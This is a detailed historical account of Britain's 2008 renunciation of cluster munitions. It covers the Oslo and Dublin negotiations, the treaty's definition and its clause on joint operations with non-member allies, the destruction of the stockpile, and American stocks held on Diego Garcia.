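# Gordon Brown's 2008 decision to give up Britain's cluster munitions, and its use as a precedent for weapons bans

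## British cluster munitions and the campaign to ban them, up to May 2008

On 28 May 2008 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, including two types that its diplomats had been defending at treaty talks in Dublin. Two days later 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. Britain had recently used cluster munitions in war, and its close ally, the United States, opposed the treaty. People still cite the decision because these facts make it seem relevant to whether military powers will accept other bans, including proposed limits on autonomous weapons and advanced AI.

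### The weapon and the British stockpile

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and releases many smaller explosive charges, or submunitions, over an area. A typical artillery submunition weighs about 300 grams, measures about 40 millimetres across, and has a shaped charge that pierces armour and a body that bursts into fragments (King, Dullum and Østern, *M85*, 2007). Armies valued the weapon because a single shot could cover a scattered target such as a group of vehicles.

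The wide area that cluster munitions cover also endangers civilians. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history by a UN researcher who attended the negotiations, reports that one French artillery shell, the F.1, scattered 63 submunitions over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. Anyone living in that area is as exposed as the soldiers there. Some submunitions fail to explode during the attack, lie in fields and gardens, and go off months or years later when somebody disturbs them. *Cluster Munitions (No. 4)* (Caton, 2007), a House of Commons motion, cited the charity Handicap International's estimate that armed forces had dropped some 440 million submunitions on nine countries since 1965 and that between 22 and 32 million remained unexploded. Civilians made up almost 98 per cent of the 13,306 casualties that the charity could confirm.

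Britain held the BL755 family of aircraft bombs, M26 rockets for army launchers, artillery shells containing M85 submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism, and helicopter rockets carrying M73 submunitions. It used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003. In October 2001, after charities had organised a postcard campaign, the defence minister Adam Ingram told the Commons that the government had no plans to review the weapon (Hansard, 2001). During the invasion of Iraq, he called the cluster bomb "a legal weapon that fulfils a legitimate military role" (Hansard, 2003).

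Ingram gave his fullest defence the following year, in Hansard (2004). He said British forces had used cluster bombs against dispersed Iraqi troops in the open or on the edges of built-up areas, and would otherwise have needed more powerful and more destructive munitions. This is a serious argument about the immediate effects of an attack, but it leaves out the submunitions that fail to explode. Article 36's *Out of Balance* (2011) reproduces Ingram's admission of July 2003 that his department had not reviewed civilian casualties from unexploded submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo or Afghanistan.

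### Deadlock in Geneva and the Oslo Declaration

Governments that wanted restrictions on cluster munitions sought them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN treaty on inhumane weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, all major holders of cluster munitions. For a quarter of a century, the members had not agreed even to negotiate on the weapon.

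Pressure for new rules rose sharply after Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon on a large scale in July and August 2006. At a CCW review conference that November, Sweden presented a call by 25 states for an agreement to prohibit the types that pose serious humanitarian hazards. Britain instead negotiated a text with the six powers just named and France, under which experts would only "consider further" how existing law applied to these weapons, with attention to their reliability and design. Borrie notes that this undercut a stronger proposal from the European Union, to which Britain then belonged, on the day the EU presented it. The conference adopted the British text with one paragraph removed.

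Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded on 17 November by announcing separate talks in Oslo. Norway's governing parties had pledged international action on cluster munitions in October 2005, before the Lebanon war, and its diplomats had a plan ready for when the CCW failed. The war and the weak CCW outcome made other governments willing to join. The head of the British delegation, who believed he had achieved something difficult in Geneva, later complained of having "the rug pulled from beneath us".

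Britain went to Oslo anyway. Margaret Beckett, the foreign secretary, accepted the invitation in a letter that said Britain would not want to create a "parallel track" to the CCW, and she underlined the words in ink. The Norwegians wanted Britain there because its presence would reassure other members of NATO. The British thought they would have more influence if they took part.

On 23 February 2007, 46 of the 49 states present endorsed the Oslo Declaration, and the negotiations that followed became known as the Oslo process. The 46 states committed themselves to conclude a legally binding treaty by 2008. It would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" and provide for the care of survivors, the clearance of contaminated land and the destruction of stocks. The states also agreed to consider national measures in the meantime. The declaration did not specify which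 weapons caused unacceptable harm. Støre's invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause it, but the declaration dropped "those", so the phrase could now mean some cluster munitions or all of them. The change made British and other European officials uneasy. The Norwegians kept the ambiguity deliberately, because trying to agree on a definition in Oslo would probably have broken up the meeting.

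Britain's decision to join was close. The Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Department for International Development were still consulting on the last morning, with Hilary Benn, the development secretary, pressing the other two to agree. openDemocracy's *Stop using cluster bombs say top brass* describes a leaked 2006 memo in which Benn argued that Britain and the United States should stop using the weapons, and which both other ministries disowned. Britain made its endorsement conditional on the treaty including a transition period in which states could keep their prohibited munitions until they had found alternatives.

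### "Dumb" munitions and the M85

Less than a month later, on 20 March 2007, the defence secretary, Des Browne, withdrew what the government called "dumb" cluster munitions. The Ministry of Defence (2007) told a parliamentary committee that its plan in December had been to retire them by the middle of the next decade, but that it would now do so at once. *Cluster weapons ban leaves gap in UK inventory* (Hewson, 2007) listed 3,650 RBL755 aircraft bombs, each with 147 submunitions, and the army's M26 rockets. DefenceTalk reported that the ministry expected to destroy 28 million submunitions, so the rockets must have held nearly all of them. The air force had been due to lose its bombs anyway, as ministers told the Commons in 2004 (Hansard, 2004).

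The government based its distinction on the fact that neither withdrawn type had a self-destruct mechanism. The M85 has a second fuse, which is meant to set off the charge if the main fuse fails on impact. Cooke (2008) told MPs in *Further memorandum from Head, Parliamentary Relations Team, Foreign and Commonwealth Office* that it therefore fell outside the definition of a "dumb" munition. According to JURIST's *UK military to stop using ‘dumb’ cluster bombs* (2007), Browne presented the choice as a balance between equipping troops properly and protecting civilians. For the M73, British negotiators argued instead that "direct fire" weapons should be exempt, because a helicopter's rocket flies flat towards its target while an artillery shell travels in an arc. The flatter path affects at most where the rocket lands, not how many of its submunitions fail.

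In *UK Moves Closer to Cluster Bomb Ban* (2007), the Cluster Munition Coalition, the international alliance of groups behind the campaign, welcomed the withdrawals but objected that Britain was calling the M85 "smart" when the submunition had failed in huge numbers in Lebanon. In June, another Commons motion, *M85 Cluster Submunitions* (Caton, 2007), cited Human Rights Watch's evidence of unexploded M85s in Basra, where British forces had used them in 2003.

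*M85*, a study published at the end of the year, provided better figures for the dispute. Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, wrote it with Ove Dullum, the chief scientist of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Grethe Østern, a policy adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines. They were not disinterested, since Norway's foreign ministry paid for the work and Østern was also a co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition. But Norway also owned M85s. An annex to the study describes a stock of 53,000 artillery cluster shells, some of them filled with the M85 under a German designation, which made up 40 per cent of the country's artillery ammunition. The Norwegian government had believed for many years that their failure rate was below 1 per cent, and its own defence scientist was now helping to show that this was wrong.

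King and colleagues compared results from Norwegian test firings with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon. The UN office that coordinated clearance there assigned Norwegian People's Aid sites known to contain M85s from Israeli strikes. Manufacturers and several governments had cited tests to claim failure rates below 1 per cent. Only three of the Lebanese sites had enough data for a firm figure, and the rates there were 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. King and colleagues estimated a consistent rate of around 10 per cent. They counted conservatively, leaving out cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly. At the other sites they could say only that the rate was well above 1 per cent, but that still contradicted the claim made by manufacturers and governments.

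They give three reasons why the submunitions failed more often in combat than in tests. Testers fire onto hard ground, where the impact fuse nearly always works, so the backup self-destruct device is rarely tested. In combat, gunners use different charges, and a stronger charge spins the shell faster, which damages more submunitions as they leave it. Many of the duds in Lebanon had also been damaged before they armed, and in that state neither the impact fuse nor the self-destruct device can work.

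The M85's defenders had some evidence on their side. It had done significantly better in Lebanon than American submunitions without self-destruct mechanisms, though King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the mechanism and how much from age, storage or workmanship. Some defenders also quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which counted only duds that had armed. But rough handling can arm and detonate a dud that landed unarmed. Even the promised 1 per cent dud rate would leave 100 live charges for every 10,000 submunitions fired, and nobody had a reliable way to check in advance whether a given weapon would meet it.

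### Vienna, Wellington and the British conditions

King and his co-authors presented their M85 results in December 2007 in Vienna, where 138 states had registered for the next major conference of the Oslo process. The draft text had by then changed to Britain's disadvantage. It now banned cluster munitions outright, defined them broadly, and left three blank lines for exclusions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for its exemption. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland replied that accuracy and reliability should decide which weapons were acceptable, and cited the Red Cross, which had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" types. The Red Cross delegation answered that these words described the faults of nearly every cluster munition and did not justify exempting some. Borrie judges that the M85 study settled who bore the burden of proof. He was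 close to the campaign's side of the argument, and Norway funded his history, but the later talks support his judgement, since exemptions based on failure rates never regained support.

Other states shared Britain's resistance. About 15, most of them American allies, formed what participants called the Like-minded group. They disagreed about which weapons to exempt, but they were all irritated at having so little control over the process and worried about interoperability, the ability of a treaty member's forces to operate with those of an ally that has not joined. The draft treaty prohibited assisting anyone in the use of cluster munitions. A British officer who helped to plan a coalition operation, or who called for air support and got an American cluster bomb, might therefore face prosecution.

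The United States encouraged this worry. In late 2007 its embassies circulated a paper on the risk of "criminalizing" cooperation within NATO, and about two months later Britain co-sponsored an Australian paper that raised almost identical points. Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, argues that leaked American cables support the view that Washington manufactured the issue to slow its allies down. It may have done so, but the draft's wording on assistance did give military lawyers in several countries reason to read it with care. Norway, also a NATO member, thought that allies could solve such problems in practice, as they already did when they had signed different treaties.

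Throughout this period, Britain and its partners also kept working through the CCW. In November 2007 its members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions over seven weeks of meetings in 2008. The talks kept the United States engaged and gave the Like-minded states an alternative if the Oslo treaty proved too strict. At the January session, Britain, France and Germany pushed for a definition that excluded weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, with self-destruct mechanisms or with direct fire. Agreement on such a text could have given them leverage to seek similar exceptions in the Oslo definition. The delegates produced a single page, in which *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) counts more than 50 possible permutations.

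The government sounded more supportive of a ban at home than in its diplomacy. In a major policy speech in November 2007, Brown said that Britain's aim was to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians. He was repeating the Oslo formula, and his officials could still maintain that the M85 caused no such harm. But Brown had now publicly endorsed that standard, and a few weeks later the M85 study made it very hard to argue that the weapon met it.

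On 30 January 2008 campaigners from Landmine Action and Oxfam, with a group of parliamentarians, put their case to three ministers over breakfast in the office of the foreign secretary, David Miliband. Browne defended the army's need for the M85. The visitors left with the impression that the government wanted to be inside the treaty, which suggested that a British walkout was less likely than it seemed abroad.

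At the Wellington conference the following month, British diplomats counted about five "red lines" in the draft and adopted a strategy of deliberate confrontation they called "shock and recover". They argued again for keeping the M85 and, through the direct-fire exemption, the M73. They also wanted a transition period and protection for joint operations. The New Zealand chair, Don MacKay, refused to let anyone rewrite the text before Dublin, and some 30 developing and affected countries, alarmed by the pressure, asked him to stand firm. In the end he attached the national proposals to the draft as a compendium. Britain said it could not support the whole draft, then endorsed the conference's declaration, which was a condition for negotiating in Dublin.

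Shortly before the Dublin conference opened on 19 May, Landmine Action and its partners commissioned a poll of nearly 2,000 British adults. Almost 80 per cent wanted the government to support a treaty banning the use of cluster bombs, and half said they would be very disappointed if it did not adopt one. The results deserve some caution because campaigners commissioned the poll. The organisers made sure that the government's political advisers saw it. Britain's formal demands had not changed since Wellington, and officials were beginning to worry about American stocks at bases on British territory. Borrie records that in mid-May it was still unclear what position Britain would take on the M85 and the M73.

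## How Britain changed position in Dublin, 19 to 30 May 2008

The Dublin conference opened on Monday 19 May at Croke Park, a Gaelic football stadium. Its chair, the Irish diplomat Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, knew the British government well, having spent much of his career on the Northern Ireland peace process and recently served as ambassador in London. He told delegates on the first day that they would adopt a treaty by the end of the following week. He had little room for delay, because Céline Dion was due to sing in the stadium on the evening of Friday 30 May. Translation and legal checks also needed time, which left eight or nine working days for negotiation.

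### The first week

On the opening day, *The Times* published a letter in which several retired British generals urged the government to give up its remaining cluster munitions and agree to the strongest possible ban. The signatories included Sir Michael Rose and Sir Rupert Smith, both recent field commanders. Borrie records that the idea came from Simon Conway, a former army officer who ran Landmine Action. Lord Ramsbotham, himself a retired general, helped to find the other signatories. The letter was therefore part of the campaign rather than a spontaneous protest by soldiers. But because its signatories had commanded troops, a minister could not easily tell them they didn't understand what an army needs.

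On Wednesday 21 May, after Brown was asked a question in Parliament, his spokesperson made the first of two Downing Street statements that people often treat as one. According to the statement, quoted in Cluster Munition Coalition's *UK Comes In From The Cold On Cluster Bomb Ban* (2008), Brown had told his negotiators to "work intensively" to ban cluster bombs that cause unacceptable harm to civilians, and had asked the Ministry of Defence to assess the munitions still in use "to ensure that there is no risk to civilians". He did not promise to give up any weapon. The instruction to negotiators only repeated the Oslo formula, but the request to the ministry went further. "No risk" is a much harder standard to meet than no "unacceptable harm", and the M85, given its record in Lebanon, could not meet it. Conway said that campaigners now expected Britain to give up both the M85 and the M73.

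The talks on the definition were already moving towards a ban on both British weapons. Don MacKay, who had chaired the Wellington conference, ran these talks in open meetings, with the Red Cross and campaigners in the room. When a government sought an exemption, he asked what the weapon would do to civilians, and he often called on Colin King, lead author of the M85 study, for a technical opinion. On Thursday 22 May, MacKay was ready to give O'Ceallaigh a text that would ban both weapons.

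Britain lost its demand for a transition period on Friday 23 May. It had endorsed the Oslo Declaration on condition that the treaty include one, and Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland had now proposed it. When O'Ceallaigh raised the subject, the Swiss suggested leaving it until Tuesday, and Britain, Japan, Denmark and Slovakia supported them. Mexico replied that other delegations were ready to give their views at once. Nearly 60 of them then spoke, all against a transition period of any kind. Britain asked the chair to appoint somebody to hold informal talks on it. Venezuela answered that 80 per cent of the conference opposed even considering a transition period, and delegates applauded. The Germans consulted other governments over the weekend but changed nobody's mind.

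### How the definition worked

The adopted text, published by the United Nations, defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The treaty bans every such weapon unless an exclusion applies. Some exclusions are uncontroversial, such as the one for munitions that release flares or smoke. Another, which Britain insisted on at a late stage, covers munitions designed only for air defence. Other weapons with explosive submunitions are exempt only if they meet all five conditions in Article 2(2)(c).

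| Condition | M85 | M73 | SMArt 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions in each munition | No: 49 in the British shell | Yes: nine in each warhead | Yes: two in each shell |
| Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg | No: about 0.3 kg | No: far below 4 kg | Yes |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target | No | No | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | No: its mechanism is not electronic | No: it has none | Yes |
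| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Banned | Banned | Not banned |

The M73 came closest to the limit on the number of submunitions. Human Rights Watch and an American army manual, *HE warheads for the 2.75-inch rocket*, both give nine per warhead, one below the limit. But its submunitions are far lighter than the required 4 kilograms each. Nine above that weight would together weigh over 36 kilograms, whereas General Dynamics' *Hydra-70 2.75-inch (70mm) Family of Rockets* (2020) lists other complete warheads for this type of rocket at between 4.2 and 4.4 kilograms. The M73 also has no sensor to find a target and no mechanism to destroy or disable itself. Direct fire did not prevent duds, as Human Rights Watch lists a 6 per cent failure rate for the M73 in American stocks.

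The German SMArt 155 is an artillery shell whose two submunitions use sensors to look for individual targets such as vehicles. Borrie names it among the weapons that the clause exempts, which implies that each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms. The treaty bans the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, even though it also uses sensors to look for individual targets, because it carries too many submunitions and each is too light.

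Under the exemptions that Britain and its partners had sought in Geneva that January, a weapon would have needed only one of several features. Britain would have kept the M85 because it had a self-destruct mechanism, and the M73 because it was a direct-fire weapon with few submunitions. MacKay's text used some of the same features but made an important change by requiring a weapon to meet every condition.

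The Vienna draft had already shifted the burden of proof to governments seeking exemptions, and this mattered most for the M73. British forces had never used that weapon, so campaigners would have struggled to show that it did unacceptable harm. Instead, Britain had to explain why a weapon with no self-destruct mechanism was safe enough to keep.

Governments that owned some of the exempted weapons helped to write the clause. France wanted the upper weight limit in the definition so that it could keep its APACHE runway-attack weapon, and French officials had been discussing the idea quietly with Norway since the Wellington conference. Both countries also wanted to protect the Franco-Swedish BONUS shell, which resembles the SMArt 155. MacKay left weight out of his text of 22 May because some delegations seemed confused about its purpose, but Norway reintroduced it the following week with an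 explanatory paper. There was also a humanitarian case for exempting shells with two sensor-guided submunitions, since they do not scatter explosives over a wide area and leave few duds. Britain concentrated on defending two weapons for which nobody could make that case convincingly.

### From the night of 27 May to adoption

On the afternoon of Tuesday 27 May, O'Ceallaigh took back control of the whole text and began meeting delegations one at a time. His team held more than 30 such meetings that day, asking each government whether it could accept the definition, the absence of a transition period and the article on joint operations with non-members, and whether it had any other problem. Hundreds of delegates waited until nine o'clock, when he sent them back to their hotels.

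John Duncan, the head of the British delegation, spent much of the day on the phone to London. Early in the evening he hinted to O'Ceallaigh that a major announcement was coming, but said that Britain still needed some points settled. One was the wording on American bases in British territory, the last serious obstacle, and late that night the British stopped insisting on it. They had already obtained a smaller change to the treaty's rules on small bombs released from dispensers on aircraft. Britain feared that these rules might cover the whole rocket system on its helicopters, including rockets without submunitions. The drafters exempted anything "self-propelled", so Britain could keep the system after losing the M73.

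Late on Tuesday *The Guardian* reported on its website that the government was preparing to scrap its entire arsenal of cluster bombs. O'Ceallaigh's team worked until half past one. They fixed the lower weight limit at 4 kilograms, ruled out a transition period, and agreed that reopening any part of the package might undo the rest.

Brown made the second statement on Wednesday 28 May. Scoop's *Breakthrough On Cluster Bombs Draws Closer* (2008) carries the full text. He had now instructed his negotiators to support a ban on "all cluster bombs, including those currently in service". He was giving up weapons that he had placed under review a week earlier but kept in the arsenal. He did not mention the Ministry of Defence's assessment or its findings.

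Agreement was still not certain. O'Ceallaigh met the African and Latin American delegations over lunch, and both groups questioned him hard about the exclusions. Then Lebanon threatened to reject the treaty unless it "strongly" encouraged states that had used cluster munitions to help clear them. Britain had opposed the word as poor drafting, but Duncan phoned London and got permission to accept it within two minutes. Early that evening, after more than two hours of supportive speeches, the delegates agreed to adopt the treaty. On Friday 30 May, 107 states formally adopted it. This settled the text, but each government still had to decide whether to sign and ratify the treaty.

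### Why Brown gave up the weapons

The political scientist Margarita Petrova, in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), offers a two-part explanation. Rhetorical entrapment is pressure on a government to act in line with principles it has publicly endorsed. Normative enticement is the credit a government can expect for taking the lead. The public record fits both parts. Brown had adopted the Oslo formula in his speech of November 2007, and campaigners held him to it. Conway welcomed the statement of 21 May as Brown "making good on his previous public commitment". Oxfam, which was working with the government on a proposed Arms Trade Treaty, had joined the campaign partly because it feared Britain's stance on cluster munitions would damage the country's credibility as a leader on arms control. When Brown announced his decision, he presented it as building on British leadership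 on landmines and the Arms Trade Treaty.

These documents show what campaigners said to the government and how Brown wanted people to see the decision. They do not show that the campaigners' pressure changed his mind, though that is a reasonable inference. Entrapment also does not explain the timing very well. The government had defended the M85 for 15 months after endorsing the Oslo formula, while the meaning of "unacceptable harm" was still open to argument. That ambiguity disappeared in the first week at Dublin, because the conference was about to define which weapons the phrase covered.

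Borrie thinks the political choice came in the middle of that first week. He interviewed more than 90 people for his history, including O'Ceallaigh and several of his team, but he infers this point from British behaviour. On Tuesday night Britain dropped several apparently grave objections at almost the same time. That makes more sense if ministers had already decided to join and Duncan was holding out for the best terms than if they were still deciding. The statement of 21 May supports this reading, since it tied the prime minister personally to the success of the talks and made a walkout more embarrassing.

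Some of the evidence points to a later date. O'Ceallaigh told Borrie that until late on Tuesday he was "by no means certain" that Britain could join the consensus. Borrie's earlier article, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, notes that the delegation fought very hard for the M73 and that nobody could tell until Tuesday night whether Britain would accept losing it. The earlier and later dates can both be right if Brown made two decisions. He had probably decided by 21 May that Britain should join the treaty, but nothing in the record shows that he had also decided by then to give up the M73. He may have hoped that a helicopter rocket with only nine submunitions would be exempted, but the draft text ruled that out from 22 May.

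Domestic politics gave Brown a further reason to want a success. Landmine Action and its partners told their political contacts that, given the results of their poll, a British walkout would be a public relations disaster. On 22 May Labour lost the Crewe and Nantwich by-election to the Conservatives, who overturned a majority of 7,000. The first Downing Street statement came the day before the vote, so the defeat cannot explain it, although Borrie describes growing foreboding in Downing Street beforehand. The defeat may have made the second statement more attractive, but that too is inference. No direct evidence links the by-election to the decision, and the poll measured support for a ban without asking whether people would change their vote over it.

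The weakness of the military case probably mattered more. Governments that had used cluster munitions rarely explained at any length why they needed them. Evidence from Lebanon had discredited Britain's main technical claim for the M85, its self-destruct mechanism, and retired commanders were now saying publicly that the army could manage without the weapon. French officials had reached a similar view of their own stocks. One told Borrie that a review completed shortly before the Wellington conference had found most of the French arsenal to be of limited use. The weak military case helps explain why Brown could give the weapons up, but not why he did so in the last week of May.

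Serving officers may have disagreed with the retired ones. Colin Brown's *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed* (2008) reported, without naming a source, that the prime minister had overruled defence chiefs, who wanted to keep "smart" weapons for use against massed troops or insurgents. The claim is plausible, because the defence secretary had argued for the M85 at the ministers' breakfast in January, and because the prime minister announced the ban only a week after ordering the ministry's review. But it rests on a single newspaper report, which does not show how strongly the chiefs objected or whether they had already accepted that they would lose.

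### Britain's effect on the treaty

Campaigners gave Britain a lot of credit. Conway told Colin Brown that the announcement was "the breakthrough we were looking for" and would encourage other countries to compromise. He was more careful in the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Brown Commits To Banning All Cluster Bombs* (2008), saying the treaty was "not yet in the bag" but Gordon Brown's commitment would do much to help in the last hours. Campaigners also had a reason to be generous with their praise, because it would make it harder for the government to retreat.

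By Tuesday the Irish team were confident of getting a treaty with or without Britain. But they worried about the other American allies that owned cluster munitions, which were nervous about joining and would find it harder if Britain stayed out.

The sequence of events supports the Irish view. MacKay had written a text that banned the M85 and the M73 several days before Brown accepted it, so Britain did not bring about the broad definition. The statement of 21 May may have helped the mood in the talks on the definition, but they were well advanced by then, and Borrie says nobody can quantify the statement's effect. The announcement of 28 May did not soften the allies' position on joint operations either. Oxfam's Anna Macdonald called on Australia and Canada to follow Britain's lead. That afternoon Conway and two colleagues asked for tighter wording, and the Canadian and British heads of delegation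 jointly refused.

France and Germany were also changing position, each for its own reasons. During the first week, before Brown's decision, the French defence minister announced that France would scrap its M26 rockets. Germany renounced all types of cluster munition on 30 May, two days after Brown's decision. Britain's change may have made this easier for the German government, since Borrie thinks that both France and Germany wanted political cover from Britain within NATO. But the treaty text already required Germany to give up these weapons if it joined, and allowed it to keep the SMArt 155.

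Brown's announcement may have had its clearest effect on the governments that had opposed him. African states disliked the exclusions and the article on joint operations, and O'Ceallaigh left his lunchtime meeting unsure whether they would accept the package. When Zambia endorsed it for the African group a few hours later, its deputy foreign minister praised Brown's decision to destroy the British stockpile. He did not say that the decision had changed the group's position, but an unwelcome compromise is easier to accept when a former opponent has just made a large concession.

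Japan, which had a large stockpile of cluster munitions and had indicated that it might not support the text, joined the consensus on 30 May. Borrie gives more weight to pressure from the Japanese press and public than to Britain's example. Finland, Slovakia and Estonia, also reluctant owners, let the treaty pass but said they would have to think carefully about whether to join it.

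## What Britain gave up, what it kept and who followed, 2008 to 2026

American allies' decisions about joining the treaty depended heavily on what would happen when their forces fought beside a country that kept cluster munitions.

### Article 21 and the alliance

Article 1(1)(c) forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do something the treaty prohibits. Britain and other American allies had feared that this rule could lead to prosecutions over joint operations. According to the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*, the State Department official Stephen Mull warned during the Dublin talks that the draft might cut off American disaster relief, because American ships carry cluster munitions.

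The negotiators dealt with the problem in Article 21. Paragraph 1 requires members to encourage other states to join. Paragraph 2 requires them to tell non-member allies about their own obligations, to promote the treaty's norms, and to make their "best efforts" to discourage the use of cluster munitions. Paragraph 3 lets members and their soldiers take part in operations with non-members that might do things the treaty forbids, "notwithstanding" Article 1. Under paragraph 4, a member still may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control".

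That last condition is narrow, because an officer in a coalition rarely has exclusive control over another country's weapons. A British officer who calls for air support and leaves the choice of bomb to an American squadron does not break the condition, even if the squadron is likely to drop a cluster bomb.

Campaigners saw a loophole in paragraph 4, which lists what members still may not do but leaves out assistance. Britain concluded that paragraph 3 overrides the ban on assistance during joint operations. Campaigners read paragraph 3 as protecting soldiers who take part in a joint operation, but not those who knowingly help with a cluster munition strike. They also argued that a government can hardly discourage an ally from using a weapon while helping to use it. The wording supports Britain's reading more strongly, but the campaigners' reading is closer to the treaty's purpose.

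The main defence of Article 21 was that American allies would not have joined the treaty without it. The Arms Control Association judged in 2008 that this "rather broad exemption" had made it much easier for those allies to support the treaty. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is some evidence against the claim. It also forbids assistance and has no equivalent of Article 21, yet Britain and most of NATO joined it and dealt with joint operations in their own laws. But cluster munitions were a bigger part of American firepower than mines, so allied officers were more likely to become involved in their use. Article 21 probably brought in some hesitant governments, though a narrower version might have been enough.

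### The 2010 Act and the end of the stockpile

Britain signed the treaty in Oslo on 3 December 2008. Parliament passed the Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act in March 2010, and the government ratified the treaty on 4 May, two days before the general election that removed Labour from office. Anyone who breaks the Act faces up to 14 years in prison.

Section 9 of the Act makes Article 21 a defence in court. People charged with many of the Act's offences can escape conviction by showing that they acted in the course of an international military operation. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, a profile by the campaign's research arm, reports that MPs from several parties pressed ministers on what this would allow. The government replied that British troops could not request cluster munitions where the choice was theirs alone, but "could facilitate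 operations" in which a partner might use them.

The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-UK CLUSTER MUNITIONS DIALOGUE* (2009), a confidential cable that WikiLeaks later published, records British representatives saying in February 2009 that British pilots serving in American units could legally fire cluster munitions. The representatives warned that ministers might not accept this, and by May the government had decided to prohibit it, a stricter policy than its own reading of the law required. The prohibition did not extend to British personnel elsewhere in the chain of command or in headquarters.

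The same cable casts doubt on how seriously Britain took the duty to discourage its allies from using cluster munitions. German officials had suggested that NATO's council recognise a request from treaty members that the alliance not use the weapons. The Americans wanted to prevent this, and Nicolas Pickard, the head of the British side, agreed that a council ruling would not be helpful. Britain had by then signed the treaty but not ratified it.

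Britain carried out the disarmament itself quickly and thoroughly. Its declared stock came to 190,828 munitions, as Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's figures show.

| Type | Munitions | Submunitions |
|---|---|---|
| BL755 family of aircraft bombs | 3,687 | 541,989 |
| M26 rockets | 43,692 | 28,137,648 |
| M483 artillery shells | 82,900 | 7,295,200 |
| L20A1 artillery shells, with M85 submunitions | 55,978 | 2,742,922 |
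| M261 helicopter rockets, with M73 submunitions | 4,571 | 41,139 |
| Total | 190,828 | 38,758,898 |

The M85 and the M73 made up about a third of the munitions but only 7 per cent of the submunitions. Des Browne had withdrawn the bombs and the M26 rockets in March 2007. An Italian contractor had finished destroying the M483 shells by July 2008, so that work had almost certainly begun before Brown's announcement. Most of the British stock was therefore already due for destruction when he spoke. His decision mattered because it covered the only types the armed forces still meant to keep.

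Contractors in Germany, Italy and Norway destroyed the weapons for around £40 million. They finished destroying the helicopter rockets by July 2009 and destroyed the last M26 submunition on 17 December 2013, almost five years before the treaty's deadline. The army had already begun to equip its rocket launchers with guided rockets that carry a single warhead, so it kept the launchers but could no longer scatter submunitions from them.

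The government could not destroy cluster munitions that Britain had already exported. In 2015 and 2016 the Saudi-led coalition dropped British-made BL755 bombs in Yemen. Britain said it had last supplied them in 1989, and in December 2016 Saudi Arabia promised to stop using them.

### Diego Garcia

Britain had dropped its demand for an explicit right to host foreign forces that hold cluster munitions, so the treaty had no clear rule on American stocks in British territory. The most important site was Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a large American base.

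Within days, ministers gave different impressions of what would happen to American cluster munitions in Britain. On 3 June Mark Malloch-Brown, a Foreign Office minister, told the Lords that the United States would no longer be able to keep them on British territory after the eight years allowed for destruction. Two days later Bob Ainsworth, a defence minister, said the treaty did not stop the Americans from stockpiling there, although Britain would discuss the long-term future of the stocks with them. The statements are compatible if removal was British policy and not a legal duty, which is how the government later explained it. Denmark took a more permissive view. Its negotiator, Bent Wigotski, told the Arms Control Association that Article 21 gave members no reason to support removing American stocks from their bases.

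Pickard, head of the Foreign Office's Security Policy Group, discussed the details in Washington on 6 May 2009. Ministers now wanted all permanently stored American cluster munitions removed by 2013 instead of about 2018. The American side saw little practical difficulty for Diego Garcia, because most of the munitions there were on ships. Pickard confirmed that the ships could keep them. The Americans would need a "temporary exception" to bring new stocks ashore after the treaty took effect, or to move munitions from the ships to aircraft. The two sides were working towards granting these exceptions operation by operation.

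According to the U.S. State Department cable, Pickard thought it better not to conclude the arrangement until Parliament had finished with ratification. That way, ministers could tell MPs that they had asked the Americans to remove their munitions by 2013, without "complicating/muddying the debate" by mentioning that the request was open to exceptions.

This is an American summary of what a British official said, and it does not prove that ministers adopted his advice, but what they told Parliament was consistent with it. In December 2009 the government announced that American munitions would leave Britain itself by the end of 2010 and its other territories by the end of 2013. MPs could see from the bill that section 8 would let the Foreign Secretary authorise visiting forces to hold cluster munitions or move them through British territory. When MPs asked about transit in March 2010, the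 minister Chris Bryant said the government "would be reluctant" to give permission. Parliament therefore knew about the power, but not that officials were already negotiating how the Americans would use it.

In November 2010, ahead of the timetable, Britain told the treaty's members that no foreign stockpiles remained in the country or its territories. WikiLeaks released the cable three weeks later. The Labour minister responsible for the Act insisted that it had been "our complete intention" to have no American cluster munitions anywhere on British territory.

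The new Conservative-led government gave a fuller answer on 31 January 2011. Lord Howell, a Foreign Office minister, told the Lords that there had been one exception, in which David Miliband had let the Americans keep existing stocks temporarily while they removed them. This confirms an exception for munitions being removed, but not that the two governments ever concluded the operation-by-operation arrangement for new ones. Howell said the government would consider case by case whether to tell Parliament about future authorisations, though security might limit what it could disclose. The Act does not require ministers to tell Parliament about them.

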